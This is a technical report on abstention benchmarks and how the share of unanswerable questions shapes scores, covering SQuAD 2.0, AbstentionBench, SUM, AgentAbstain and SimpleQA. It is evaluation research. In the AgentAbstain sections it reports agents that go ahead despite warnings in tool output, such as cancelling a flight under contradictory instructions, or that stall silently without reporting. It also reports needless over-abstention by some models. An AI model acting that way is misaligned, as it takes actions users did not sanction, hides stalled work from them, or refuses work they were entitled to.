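u_new = u × (π_new / π_old) / [u × (π_new / π_old) + (1 − u) × (1 − π_new) / (1 − π_old)].

This is the two-class case of a formula in Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. For the worked item it gives 1 / (1 + 0.44), or 69%, as before. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent result. If the future share of each class is unknown at training time, Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal numbers of each class and correct the outputs later.

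The correction can make a large difference. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical data sets, using equal numbers of cases from two classes, then tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. Correcting for the true share raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes cases and from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders. On breast cancer cases, where the classes were easier to separate, accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 92.6%.

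They also gave a method for when the new share is unknown. It starts from the old share, corrects every item's probability, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the share, repeating these steps until the estimate settles. On the diabetes data, it estimated the share at 24.8% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. In a separate simulation with a true share of 20%, the average estimates from only 100 new cases were between 22% and 27%.

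Both methods need reasonably accurate initial probabilities. Raising the share of unanswerable questions from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds that a question is unanswerable by nine, which magnifies small errors in low probabilities. If a model gives a question a 2% chance of being unanswerable and the true chance is 1%, the corrected figures are about 16% and 8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that when the new share is known exactly, the correction multiplies the original calibration error by at most 2κ, where κ is the larger of the two class weights divided by the smaller. Here κ is 9, so the error can grow at most 18-fold. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) finds a similar weakness in estimating an unknown share. In its two-class example, the error in the estimated share is proportional to both the predictor's calibration error and the size of the shift.

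### When the kind of question changes too

The correction, like re-weighting, assumes that the proportions of answerable and unanswerable questions change but the kinds of questions within each class don't. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. The assumption holds if an evaluator makes two tests by drawing different numbers of questions from the same two pools. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* observes, re-weighting by class leaves the distribution within each class unchanged. The assumption fails if the extra unanswerable questions come from new writers or a different editing method.

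The same paper identifies a deeper limit. In weather forecasting, today's conditions cause tomorrow's rain, so it makes little sense to assume that rain could become more or less frequent while the conditions that precede rainy and dry days stay the same. A similar doubt applies to a product that looks up documents before it answers. If its search engine gets worse, more questions become unanswerable because the retrieved passages have changed, and there is no reason to expect the new unanswerable cases to resemble the old ones.

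In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) test the assumption while holding the share of unanswerable questions constant. They drew 4,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of four data sets and trained classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to detect the unanswerable ones. Average recall was about 87% when the training and test questions came from the same data set, but fell by an average of 30.2% on the other data sets. With a simpler detector, which scored each question along a single direction in the activations, recall fell by only 7.4%, but the best cut-off still varied between data sets. Since the share was always 50%, this variation must come from differences in the questions themselves. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote questions that the passage could not answer. In the versions of Natural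 Questions and MuSiQue that Lavi and colleagues used, earlier researchers had replaced the passage containing the answer with a similar one.

Sometimes a classifier can tell answerable from unanswerable questions without reading the passage. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents. A classifier given only the questions ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 98% of the time. Another, given only the word counts of the question and passage, had a balanced accuracy of 95.3%. On SQuAD 2.0, similar text classifiers scored between 50.6% and 54.3%, where chance is 50%.

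These figures correspond roughly to evidence ratios. If the word-count classifier makes errors equally often on both kinds of question, its "unanswerable" prediction has an L of about 20 on RepLiQA. The best SQuAD result corresponds to an L of about 1.2. A model that had learned from RepLiQA to rely on such cues would gain almost nothing from them on SQuAD. Correcting for the share of unanswerable questions would not help, because the error is in L.

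Zhang and colleagues also tested whether later calibration can make up for training on the wrong kind of unanswerable question. They trained one set of detectors on unanswerable questions with their original passages and another on the same questions with the passage left blank, then calibrated both on identical examples. On SQuAD, the first set still ranked questions better. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of ranking a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one was 94.7% with the original passages and 92.3% with blanks. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. Correcting for a new share of unanswerable questions raises or lowers every u but keeps the questions in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. Keeping the passages did not help with every type of detector or every layer of the models. Abstention recall also depends on the kind of question, as it did in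 RevisitQA. In *AbstentionBench*, it ranges from nearly perfect on one data set to nearly zero on another.

### Whether a model is to blame for the wrong prior

If a model gets one question at a time and no information about the mix, its level of caution has to be set for some assumed share of unanswerable questions. Whatever that share is, an evaluator can choose a test that makes the model look overconfident or over-cautious. This is a good reason not to treat the 44-point gap in the worked example as a fault in the model, since its confidence was exactly right for the questions it was tuned to.

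Telling the model the penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives each model a confidence threshold and scores it by that threshold. It notes that this rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. The threshold also doesn't indicate how many questions lack an answer.

Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which selects the best decision rule for the least favourable class shares. A model could use it to choose a policy that is safe for any mix. Under the net score, the least favourable test consists entirely of unanswerable questions, and the only policy that never scores below zero on it is to decline everything. That policy would make the model useless on any ordinary test. The model could instead estimate the share of unanswerable questions from the questions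 themselves, but it would need to see many of them together, and a benchmark that puts each question in a separate conversation prevents this. Some experiments do signal the mix, through worked examples or the answer options.

A hidden mix of questions explains only part of the miscalibration that researchers observe. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. The question stated the allowed margin, so a hidden mix can't explain this error.

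The same study found overconfidence on hard question sets and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Adding unanswerable questions makes a test harder, so this effect would make models look more overconfident even if they had been told the share of unanswerable questions. Question format can also affect abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found an abstention rate of 34.5% on true/false questions and at most 7.4% on four-option questions under the same manipulation.

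An evaluator can separate a wrong prior from other errors if the model gives a probability that each question is unanswerable. The correction formula needs an old share, which is not recorded for a language model, but the evaluator can estimate it by finding the value that makes the corrected probabilities best fit half of the test. Neither poor ranking nor any miscalibration that remains on the other half is due to the mix. The fitted value is in effect the share built into the model's probabilities. If it is 10% on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, this is a flaw in the model only if far more than 10% of its users' questions are also unanswerable.

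## What published test sets contain: SQuAD 2.0, AbstentionBench and paired designs

In some test sets, the share of unanswerable questions results from how the questions were collected, rather than from a deliberate choice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) built one such set, SelfAware, from general questions. It collected 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, kept the 1,032 that three reviewers all judged unanswerable, and added 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects from older test sets. As a result, 31% of the set is unanswerable. If every candidate had passed the review, the share would have been 55% with the same answerable questions.

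Many other sets are half unanswerable by design. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable problems from two mathematics sets, SUM and UMWP. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced MM-UPD, which pairs unsolvable questions about images with solvable versions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built similar pairs for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, by contrast, contain only answerable questions.

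| Test set | Answerable | Unanswerable | π | Headline measure | Always-abstain policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | all | 0 | 0% | F-score | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | all | 0 | 0% | right minus wrong answers | 0 |
| RevisitQA | about 1,900 | about 675 | 26% | harmonic mean of two rates | 0% |
| SelfAware | 2,337 | 1,032 | 31% | abstention F1 | 47% |
| SQuAD 2.0, training | 86,821 | 43,498 | 33% | used for training only | (33%) |
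| SQuAD 2.0, development | 5,928 | 5,945 | 50% | word overlap, right abstentions credited | 50% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test | 4,530 | 4,332 | 49% | word overlap, right abstentions credited | 49% |
| Abstain-QA | 1,450 | 1,450 | 50% | two separate rates | 0% and 100% |
| SUM, as sampled | 284 | 284 | 50% | two separate rates | 0% and 100% |
| UMWP, as sampled | 300 | 300 | 50% | two separate rates | 0% and 100% |
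| MM-UPD | 2,095 | 2,095 | 50% | dual accuracy (both versions right) | 0% |
| AgentAbstain | 263 | 263 | 50% | paired accuracy (both versions right) | 0% |
| AbstentionBench | not published | not published | unknown | abstention recall | 100% |

The counts for SUM and UMWP were calculated from the published percentages (for example, 16.90% is 48 out of 284). The last column is calculated from the share and the measure, except for the SQuAD 2.0 test set and AgentAbstain, where it gives the figure their creators reported.

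On the sets that are half unanswerable, a model that declines everything can score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the measure. Readers therefore need to know both the share and the measure to judge whether 50% is a good score. The sets also differ in how precisely they can measure over-caution. For a true over-abstention rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points on the SQuAD 2.0 test set and about 3.5 on SUM or AgentAbstain.

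### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 dates from 2018. Its predecessor, SQuAD 1.1, contained only answerable questions, so a system could do well by picking the phrase in the passage that best matched the question. Makers of other reading tests had found unanswerable questions and removed them. For NewsQA, writers who had seen only a summary of a news article wrote questions about it, and the final dataset excluded the 9.5% of questions that had no answer in the article.

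Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted many more unanswerable questions and wanted them to be hard. They gave paid writers whole Wikipedia articles and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase that looked like an answer, which the writer highlighted. The instructions suggested starting from an answerable question and changing it. Their example changes a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization to ask how "the local government" defines it, which the paragraph doesn't say. Writers earned $10.50 an hour, with a suggested seven minutes per paragraph. The researchers discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, because such writers had often misunderstood the task and quit.

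This produced 53,775 unanswerable questions. When a system answered one, its answer exactly matched the highlighted decoy phrase about half the time. When human readers answered one, theirs matched it 46% of the time.

The share of unanswerable questions differs between training and testing because the researchers kept articles with no unanswerable questions in the training set but removed them from the development and test sets. The training set has 157 such articles out of 442. Removing 13 from the development set and 18 from the test set brought both close to an even split between answerable and unanswerable questions.

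SQuAD 2.0's main metric, F1, measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, and is different from abstention F1. Correct abstentions earn full credit, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9% on the test set, which is the share of unanswerable questions.

The strongest system in the paper, DocQA with ELMo word representations, scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0 after training on each. Human readers scored 91.2% and 89.5%. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the system's SQuAD 2.0 score was closer to that of the always-abstain policy than to the human score. Part of the 19.5-point drop comes from the addition of unanswerable questions. A system that still scored 85.8% on answerable questions but never abstained would score about 44% overall, which is below the always-abstain policy.

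The paper doesn't split the 66.3% into scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, and very different systems could have produced it. The system may still have scored 85.8% on answerable questions and declined 46% of the unanswerable ones, or it may have scored 60% and declined 73%. If a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, it would score about 82% in the first case and about 61% in the second.

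Some of the labels are also wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable in the development set and found that seven had answers. A perfect reader would answer those seven and get no credit for them. If the rate holds for the whole set, such a reader would score about 96.5%.

A separate experiment kept the share of unanswerable questions constant, at about half, and varied only their type. The researchers trained and tested the same systems on two sets of automatically generated unanswerable questions. One set paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article. The other edited existing questions by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some words with their opposites. The evaluation used the same answerable questions each time.

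| Unanswerable questions | DocQA + ELMo, development set |
|---|---|
| Edited by rule | 89.6% |
| Paired with another paragraph | 83.0% |
| Written by people | 67.6% |

About half the questions in each of the three sets are unanswerable, yet the scores differ by up to 22 points. This system's score fell from SQuAD 1.1 to SQuAD 2.0, and it rose by more than that when rule-edited questions replaced the human-written ones.

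### How the systems learned the mix

The 2018 systems output a probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when it passes a cut-off. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each system its highest score on the development set, then used it unchanged on the test set. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable output. They suggest this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and testing.

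Bayes' rule shows roughly how large that effect is. Moving from the training mix to the development mix doubles the odds that a question is unanswerable. If a system's probabilities were correct for the training mix, a question with a 33% chance of being unanswerable there would have a 50% chance on the development set. Fitting the cut-off to the development set corrects for this implicitly, but it also makes the published development scores slightly too high, because they come from the same data that set the cut-off. The test scores avoid this bias, though they still describe systems tuned for a test in which half the questions are unanswerable.

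The human readers were also told that every paragraph would have some answerable and some unanswerable questions. A language model with neither a development set nor this hint faces a harder task than the people or the 2018 systems did, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

Hasanov and colleagues found that two newer tests, MM-UPD and AbstentionBench, have no validation set for choosing a confidence cut-off. To compare their method with others that reject low-confidence answers, they tuned the cut-offs for MM-UPD on a different collection of unsolvable image questions and those for AbstentionBench on SUM. This avoids fitting to the test data, but Lavi and colleagues found that the best cut-off varies between data sets, so the rejection methods may have lost some performance.

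### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, by four researchers at Meta, is much broader. They reviewed 82 candidate datasets and assembled 20, covering medicine, mathematics, biology, moral dilemmas and web searches, with at most 3,500 items from each. They sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the information may be out of date, the question is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear.

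AbstentionBench counts a response as abstention if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, or presents several viewpoints on a subjective question. If someone asks whether winged leopards fly faster than birds, replying that leopards have no wings also counts. Some of the items are unknown rather than unanswerable in this report's sense. For FreshQA, a set of questions about current events, AbstentionBench compared the October and December 2024 versions and marked a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed. A model trained in 2026 could know the December answer, and the benchmark would still count that answer as a failure to abstain.

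For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers made the unanswerable items themselves. They selected problems with some background before the final question, kept each original, and added a copy without the background. One copy asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but gives neither the ladder's length nor any other speed. For MediQ, a set of medical questions, they similarly added copies without any information about the patient. These four sets are therefore half unanswerable. The unanswerable copy is always shorter than its original, so a model could partly rely on length, as the word-count classifier did on RepLiQA.

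### How many of the questions are unanswerable

A figure caption in the *AbstentionBench* paper says the benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeat the number. It is probably the total number of questions, including answerable ones. Elsewhere, the paper says the benchmark has 35 times as many prompts as an earlier set of 1,000. The UK AI Security Institute's software library contains another implementation with 39,558 items, including 3,369 from SelfAware, which the original leaves out. Without SelfAware, about 36,200 items remain, so hardly any could be answerable if 35,000 were unanswerable. Yet four of the datasets alone have as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones.

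The paper doesn't give the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so readers can't calculate π from it. The missing counts matter because the researchers used precision to justify making recall their headline measure. Most models had a precision close to 1 on most datasets, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that models rarely over-abstain. They don't discuss whether an excess of unanswerable questions could have produced the high precision.

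A high share of unanswerable questions could have raised precision on some of AbstentionBench's datasets. Take a model with a recall of 66% and a precision of 95%. If half the questions are unanswerable, it needlessly declines 3.5% of the answerable ones. If nine in ten are unanswerable, it declines 31% of them. Seven of the benchmark's subsets come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should decline. If a subset has no answerable questions, any model that abstains at least once has a precision of 100%. On the four datasets that are half unanswerable, imbalance can't explain a precision near 1, so such a score would be evidence that the model rarely declines answerable questions.

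Precision was different in the institute's implementation. On a subset with at most 100 questions per dataset, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the original study, had a recall of 65.7% and a precision of only 54.2%. These seem to be pooled figures, because the recalls for the individual datasets average 66.0%, not 65.7%. If so, they relate the model's over-abstention rate to the share of unanswerable questions as follows.

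| Assumed share of unanswerable questions | Implied over-abstention rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 64% | 100% |

The share in this subset therefore can't be above 64%. For the over-abstention rate to be as low as 5%, the share would have to be about 8%, which is implausibly low for a benchmark built to test abstention. Either this model is often over-cautious or the automatic grader mistakes many of its answers for abstentions. Recall alone is a poor summary of this model, but a single run of one small model doesn't refute the claim about most models.

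The grader, which is also Llama 3.1 8B, is another possible source of error. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample, and its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it labelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. At that rate, a model that never over-abstained and had a true recall of 66% would have a measured precision of about 87% on a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable. The researchers chose a sample with many borderline cases, so the grader may do better on typical replies. The grader's prompt also states whether the model should have abstained and warns that this label may be wrong. If the grader is biased toward that label despite the warning, measured precision and recall will both be too high.

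### Reasoning training and the 24% fall

AbstentionBench's best-known result is that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The comparison covers two pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. Judging by the average recalls, the 24% appears to be in percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 35%.

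| | Right answers | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (from Llama 3.3 70B) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (from Qwen2.5 32B) | 80% | 43% |

Recall doesn't depend on the share of unanswerable questions, so the benchmark's composition doesn't explain the fall in recall. Whether the fall makes the models worse overall does depend on that share. If correct abstentions earn credit, the formula for the crossing point puts DeepSeek R1 Distill ahead of Llama 3.3 when fewer than about 13% of questions are unanswerable, and s1.1 ahead of Qwen2.5 below about 15%. These figures are rough because they use averages over datasets with very different results. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, compared with 69% for the ordinary GPT-4o, but answered 5 percentage points more questions correctly, so it would lead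 until about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A fall in recall can have two causes. The model may have become worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before and simply answer more often. Signal detection theory separates them with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(r) − z(a),

where r is abstention recall, a is the over-abstention rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A model that abstains at random has a d′ of 0. A model that becomes readier to answer lowers both r and a, and its d′ stays the same.

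The fall from 66% to 46% is compatible with both. Suppose Llama 3.3 needlessly declines 5% of answerable questions on a half-unanswerable dataset.

| | Recall | Over-abstention | d′ | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 66% | 5% | 2.06 | 93% | 77% |
| After, if only readier to answer | 46% | 1.5% | 2.06 | 97% | 62% |
| After, if over-abstention stays at 5% | 46% | 5% | 1.54 | 90% | 61% |

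The appendix to *AbstentionBench* shows F1 falling along with recall, but F1 would drop to almost the same level whether or not the models had become worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Precision would differ by only a few points near the top of its range, and the paper gives precision for the reasoning models only in charts. The published numbers therefore don't show how much of the fall in recall comes from lost discernment.

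On the paper's ladder problem, s1.1's reasoning identified the length as missing and tried several lengths, and the model then chose one of the offered answers. Recall rose when the grader also read the reasoning, so the reasoning contained doubts that were missing from the final answers. But precision fell, most of all for s1.1, whose training encourages pauses and self-criticism in its reasoning. Some of those doubts were evidently about answerable questions.

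A prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. This is consistent with the models already being able to abstain. It is weaker evidence that the prompt is harmless, because in the table above precision falls by only 4 points when needless abstentions rise from 1.5% to 5%.

The researchers also tested the Tülu 3 family of models at successive stages of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered average recall from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. They suspected that rewarding checkable answers teaches models to give definite answers. A drop of one or two points is much too small to explain a 24-point fall.

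### What SUM and UMWP add

SUM provides better evidence on this question. Its competition-level mathematics problems were altered by deleting or blurring key information, adding unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, or removing the question itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues gave these problems to five reasoning models and explicitly told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. Abstention recall ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B.

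In some failures, which the paper calls cognitive fixation, a model kept going over the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). The paper counts this as a failure to abstain, but such a reply is neither an answer nor an abstention, so it falls outside the five outcomes in the first section. An evaluator who penalizes wrong answers would have to decide whether to penalize these replies too.

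The researchers interrupted the models at points during the reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model abstained correctly at one of those points. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and by the end of the reasoning most of these classified over 80% of problems correctly as answerable or unanswerable. The classifiers may have relied on traces of the artificial editing, so this accuracy doesn't prove that the model had detected what was missing.

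Their remedy monitors these internal signals and steers the model toward abstaining when they indicate an unanswerable problem. The next table gives the results on SUM for three of the five models.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
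| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Recall more than tripled for the first two models, while their share of right answers fell by one to two and a half points. A model that had lost the ability to recognise unanswerable problems could not have improved this much with so small a loss, so most of these two models' failure seems to come from being too ready to answer. If correct abstentions earn credit, the remedy raises every model's score on SUM once more than about 6% of the problems are unanswerable.

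When a model fails to solve an answerable problem, the table doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer, a needless abstention and an unfinished reply. Results on UMWP, a set of easier word problems, went in the same direction, but the stronger models had less room to improve. Qwen3-14B already declined 82% of the unanswerable problems there.

### Paired tests: MM-UPD and AgentAbstain

Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one on the same subject makes the two sets more similar, which equal numbers alone don't guarantee. In MM-UPD, the unsolvable version lacks the correct option in 820 pairs, has options that don't fit the question in 919, and has an image unrelated to the question in 356. MM-UPD's dual accuracy is the paired accuracy described earlier.

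*Unsolvable Problem Detection* accepts "none of the above" or "I cannot answer" on the unsolvable versions of its questions, or, for mismatched images, a statement that the image is irrelevant. When the options are the problem, it also accepts an answer similar to the correct option that was removed. This is fair to a model that knows the answer and ignores the list, but the resulting rate doesn't measure only abstention.

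AgentAbstain applies the same idea to actions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues generated 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version, but a single change makes it wrong to proceed with the other. The change might be a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or a warning that appears partway through the task. When told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, several models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. The benchmark counts a refusal or a request for clarification as abstention, but in tasks that change something, such as sending a payment, the agent must also refrain from the critical action.

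A policy that ignores the content of the task can get at most 25% of the pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, though they reached these scores in different ways.

| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Pairs right | Right decisions if 10% of tasks call for abstention | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 88% | 70% |
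| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 77% | 79% |

The two models make the same share of right decisions when about 51% of tasks call for abstention, which is almost exactly the share in the benchmark. Gemini would be clearly better for an operator whose tasks should nearly all go ahead, but the headline score doesn't show this.

Paired accuracy adds little information beyond the two separate rates here. Success on one half of a pair is almost unrelated to success on the other (the correlation averages −0.10 across the 17 models), so paired accuracy is close to the product of the two rates, which is 59.2% for Gemini and 60.4% for Opus. The twins are useful mainly because they remove differences of subject and style, and a test keeps that advantage if it reports the two rates separately.

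### Credit for doing nothing

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took no critical action but did not report a problem. The benchmark scores this as a failure because the user can't tell that the task has stalled, though one could argue that the agent did no harm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recalculated paired accuracy with half credit and with full credit for silent inaction.

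| | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Rank correlation with the original order | – | 0.958 | 0.809 |

(The first column differs slightly from the headline figures because the analysis excluded failed runs slightly differently.) With half credit, the order hardly changes, although the tie at the top becomes a lead of more than 5 points. With full credit, Opus drops from second place to fifth and GPT-5.1 drops to last, while Kimi K2.5, which stalls silently in 38% of these runs, gains 24 points. The tasks and replies are the same, and half the tasks still call for abstention, so changing how a single outcome is scored can reorder models much as changing the mix does.

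### Discernment and readiness in agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculated d′ for every model, which can't be done from AbstentionBench's published figures. The values run from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models differ in discernment as well as in how readily they act. They also calculated each model's criterion, −½[z(r) + z(a)], which is 0 for an unbiased model and positive for one that leans toward acting.

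| | Abstains when it should | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.1% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.8% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.1% | 1.78 | 0.47 |

In both families the newer model abstains less often when it should, so a benchmark that reported only recall would show two declines. DeepSeek's discernment stayed about the same, but its newer model acts more readily. GPT-5.5 tells the two kinds of task apart better than GPT-5.4 did, though the 95% intervals for the two values just overlap. It abstains less only because it leans further toward acting. The 24-point fall in AbstentionBench could reflect either pattern.

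In 74% of failed runs on tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during execution, the agent received that reason in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. In another 23%, the agent never reached the reason, so it failed by not investigating enough rather than by not holding back.

An instruction should help if readiness to act is the main fault. The researchers added a strict clause to every task, telling the agent to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Paired accuracy rose from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the change was in the criterion, but d′ rose too, perhaps because the researchers wrote the clause with the benchmark's categories in mind. Opus had almost no lean to begin with, and the same clause made it too cautious.

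The gains also depend on the even split. With the clause, Gemini 3 Flash's needless abstentions rose from 5.4% to 11.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, while its recall, inferred from its d′ values, rose from about 45% to 76%. If both kinds of error count equally, the clause reduces total errors only when more than about one task in six calls for abstention.

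## Re-scoring tests in which every question has an answer: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain no unanswerable items (π = 0), so declining is right only on items the model doesn't know. The share of such items depends on the model and on how hard the test's makers looked for questions that models get wrong. At π = 0, the average score with a penalty of λ per wrong answer is c − λw, where c is the fraction of items answered correctly and w the fraction answered incorrectly. Anyone can therefore re-score a model at any penalty from its published c and w.

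### How OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The researchers had a third trainer answer a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the full set was still faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or more than one correct answer.

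While writing, each trainer also saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one reply was wrong. This filter largely determines how many of the test's answers a model doesn't know. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38.2% right, so it evidently didn't know the answers to about 61% of them. On an older trivia set that it had nearly mastered, that share would be close to zero.

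An automatic grader marks each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. A reply that neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer, such as "I don't know" or advice to search the web, is marked "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

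### The F-score and guessing

SimpleQA's headline figure is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the right answers among all questions (c) and the right answers among attempted questions (c/s, where s is the share attempted). The harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2 / (1/c + s/c) = 2c / (1 + s).

GPT-4o's F-score is 2 × 38.2 / 1.99, or 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and attempted 65%, so its F-score is 2 × 28.9 / 1.65, or 35.0%. GPT-4o would have scored 55.3% if it had declined every question it got wrong, so the F-score rewards declining over answering incorrectly.

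It also rewards some poor guesses. Suppose a model has declined one of N questions and now guesses instead, with probability p of being right. The numerator grows by 2p/N on average, and the denominator grows by 1/N whether or not the guess is right. Adding these amounts raises the fraction when 2p is greater than F, so a guess pays when

p > F / 2.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem but show only that guessing raises the expected F-score when the guess has a better than 50% chance of being right. The actual threshold is lower for any model with an F-score below 100%. It was 19% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose F-score was 8.2%. The lower a model's F-score, the more the measure encourages guessing. The F-score acts like a penalty weight of λ = F / (2 − F), which is about 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Haiku.

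For the same reason, making a test easier can change which of two models has the higher F-score. Suppose OpenAI had added easy questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered correctly. Both F-scores would rise, and a guess would need a higher chance of being right to improve either one. Claude would overtake GPT-4o once the easy questions made up more than about 26% of the enlarged test. At 50%, it would lead by 70.6% to 69.3%. Under a fixed penalty for wrong answers, the easy questions would add the same number of points to both models' scores, so the order would not change.

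### The 2024 results under a fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues mention a fixed penalty as the alternative without this loophole, though the choice of λ is somewhat arbitrary. The next table applies it to their results for eight models. All eight are now several generations old, so the table shows how models performed in 2024 and is not a guide to current products. Ranks are in brackets, and the always-abstain policy is not ranked.

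| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 (1) | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 (2) | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 (3) | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 29.3 (4) | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
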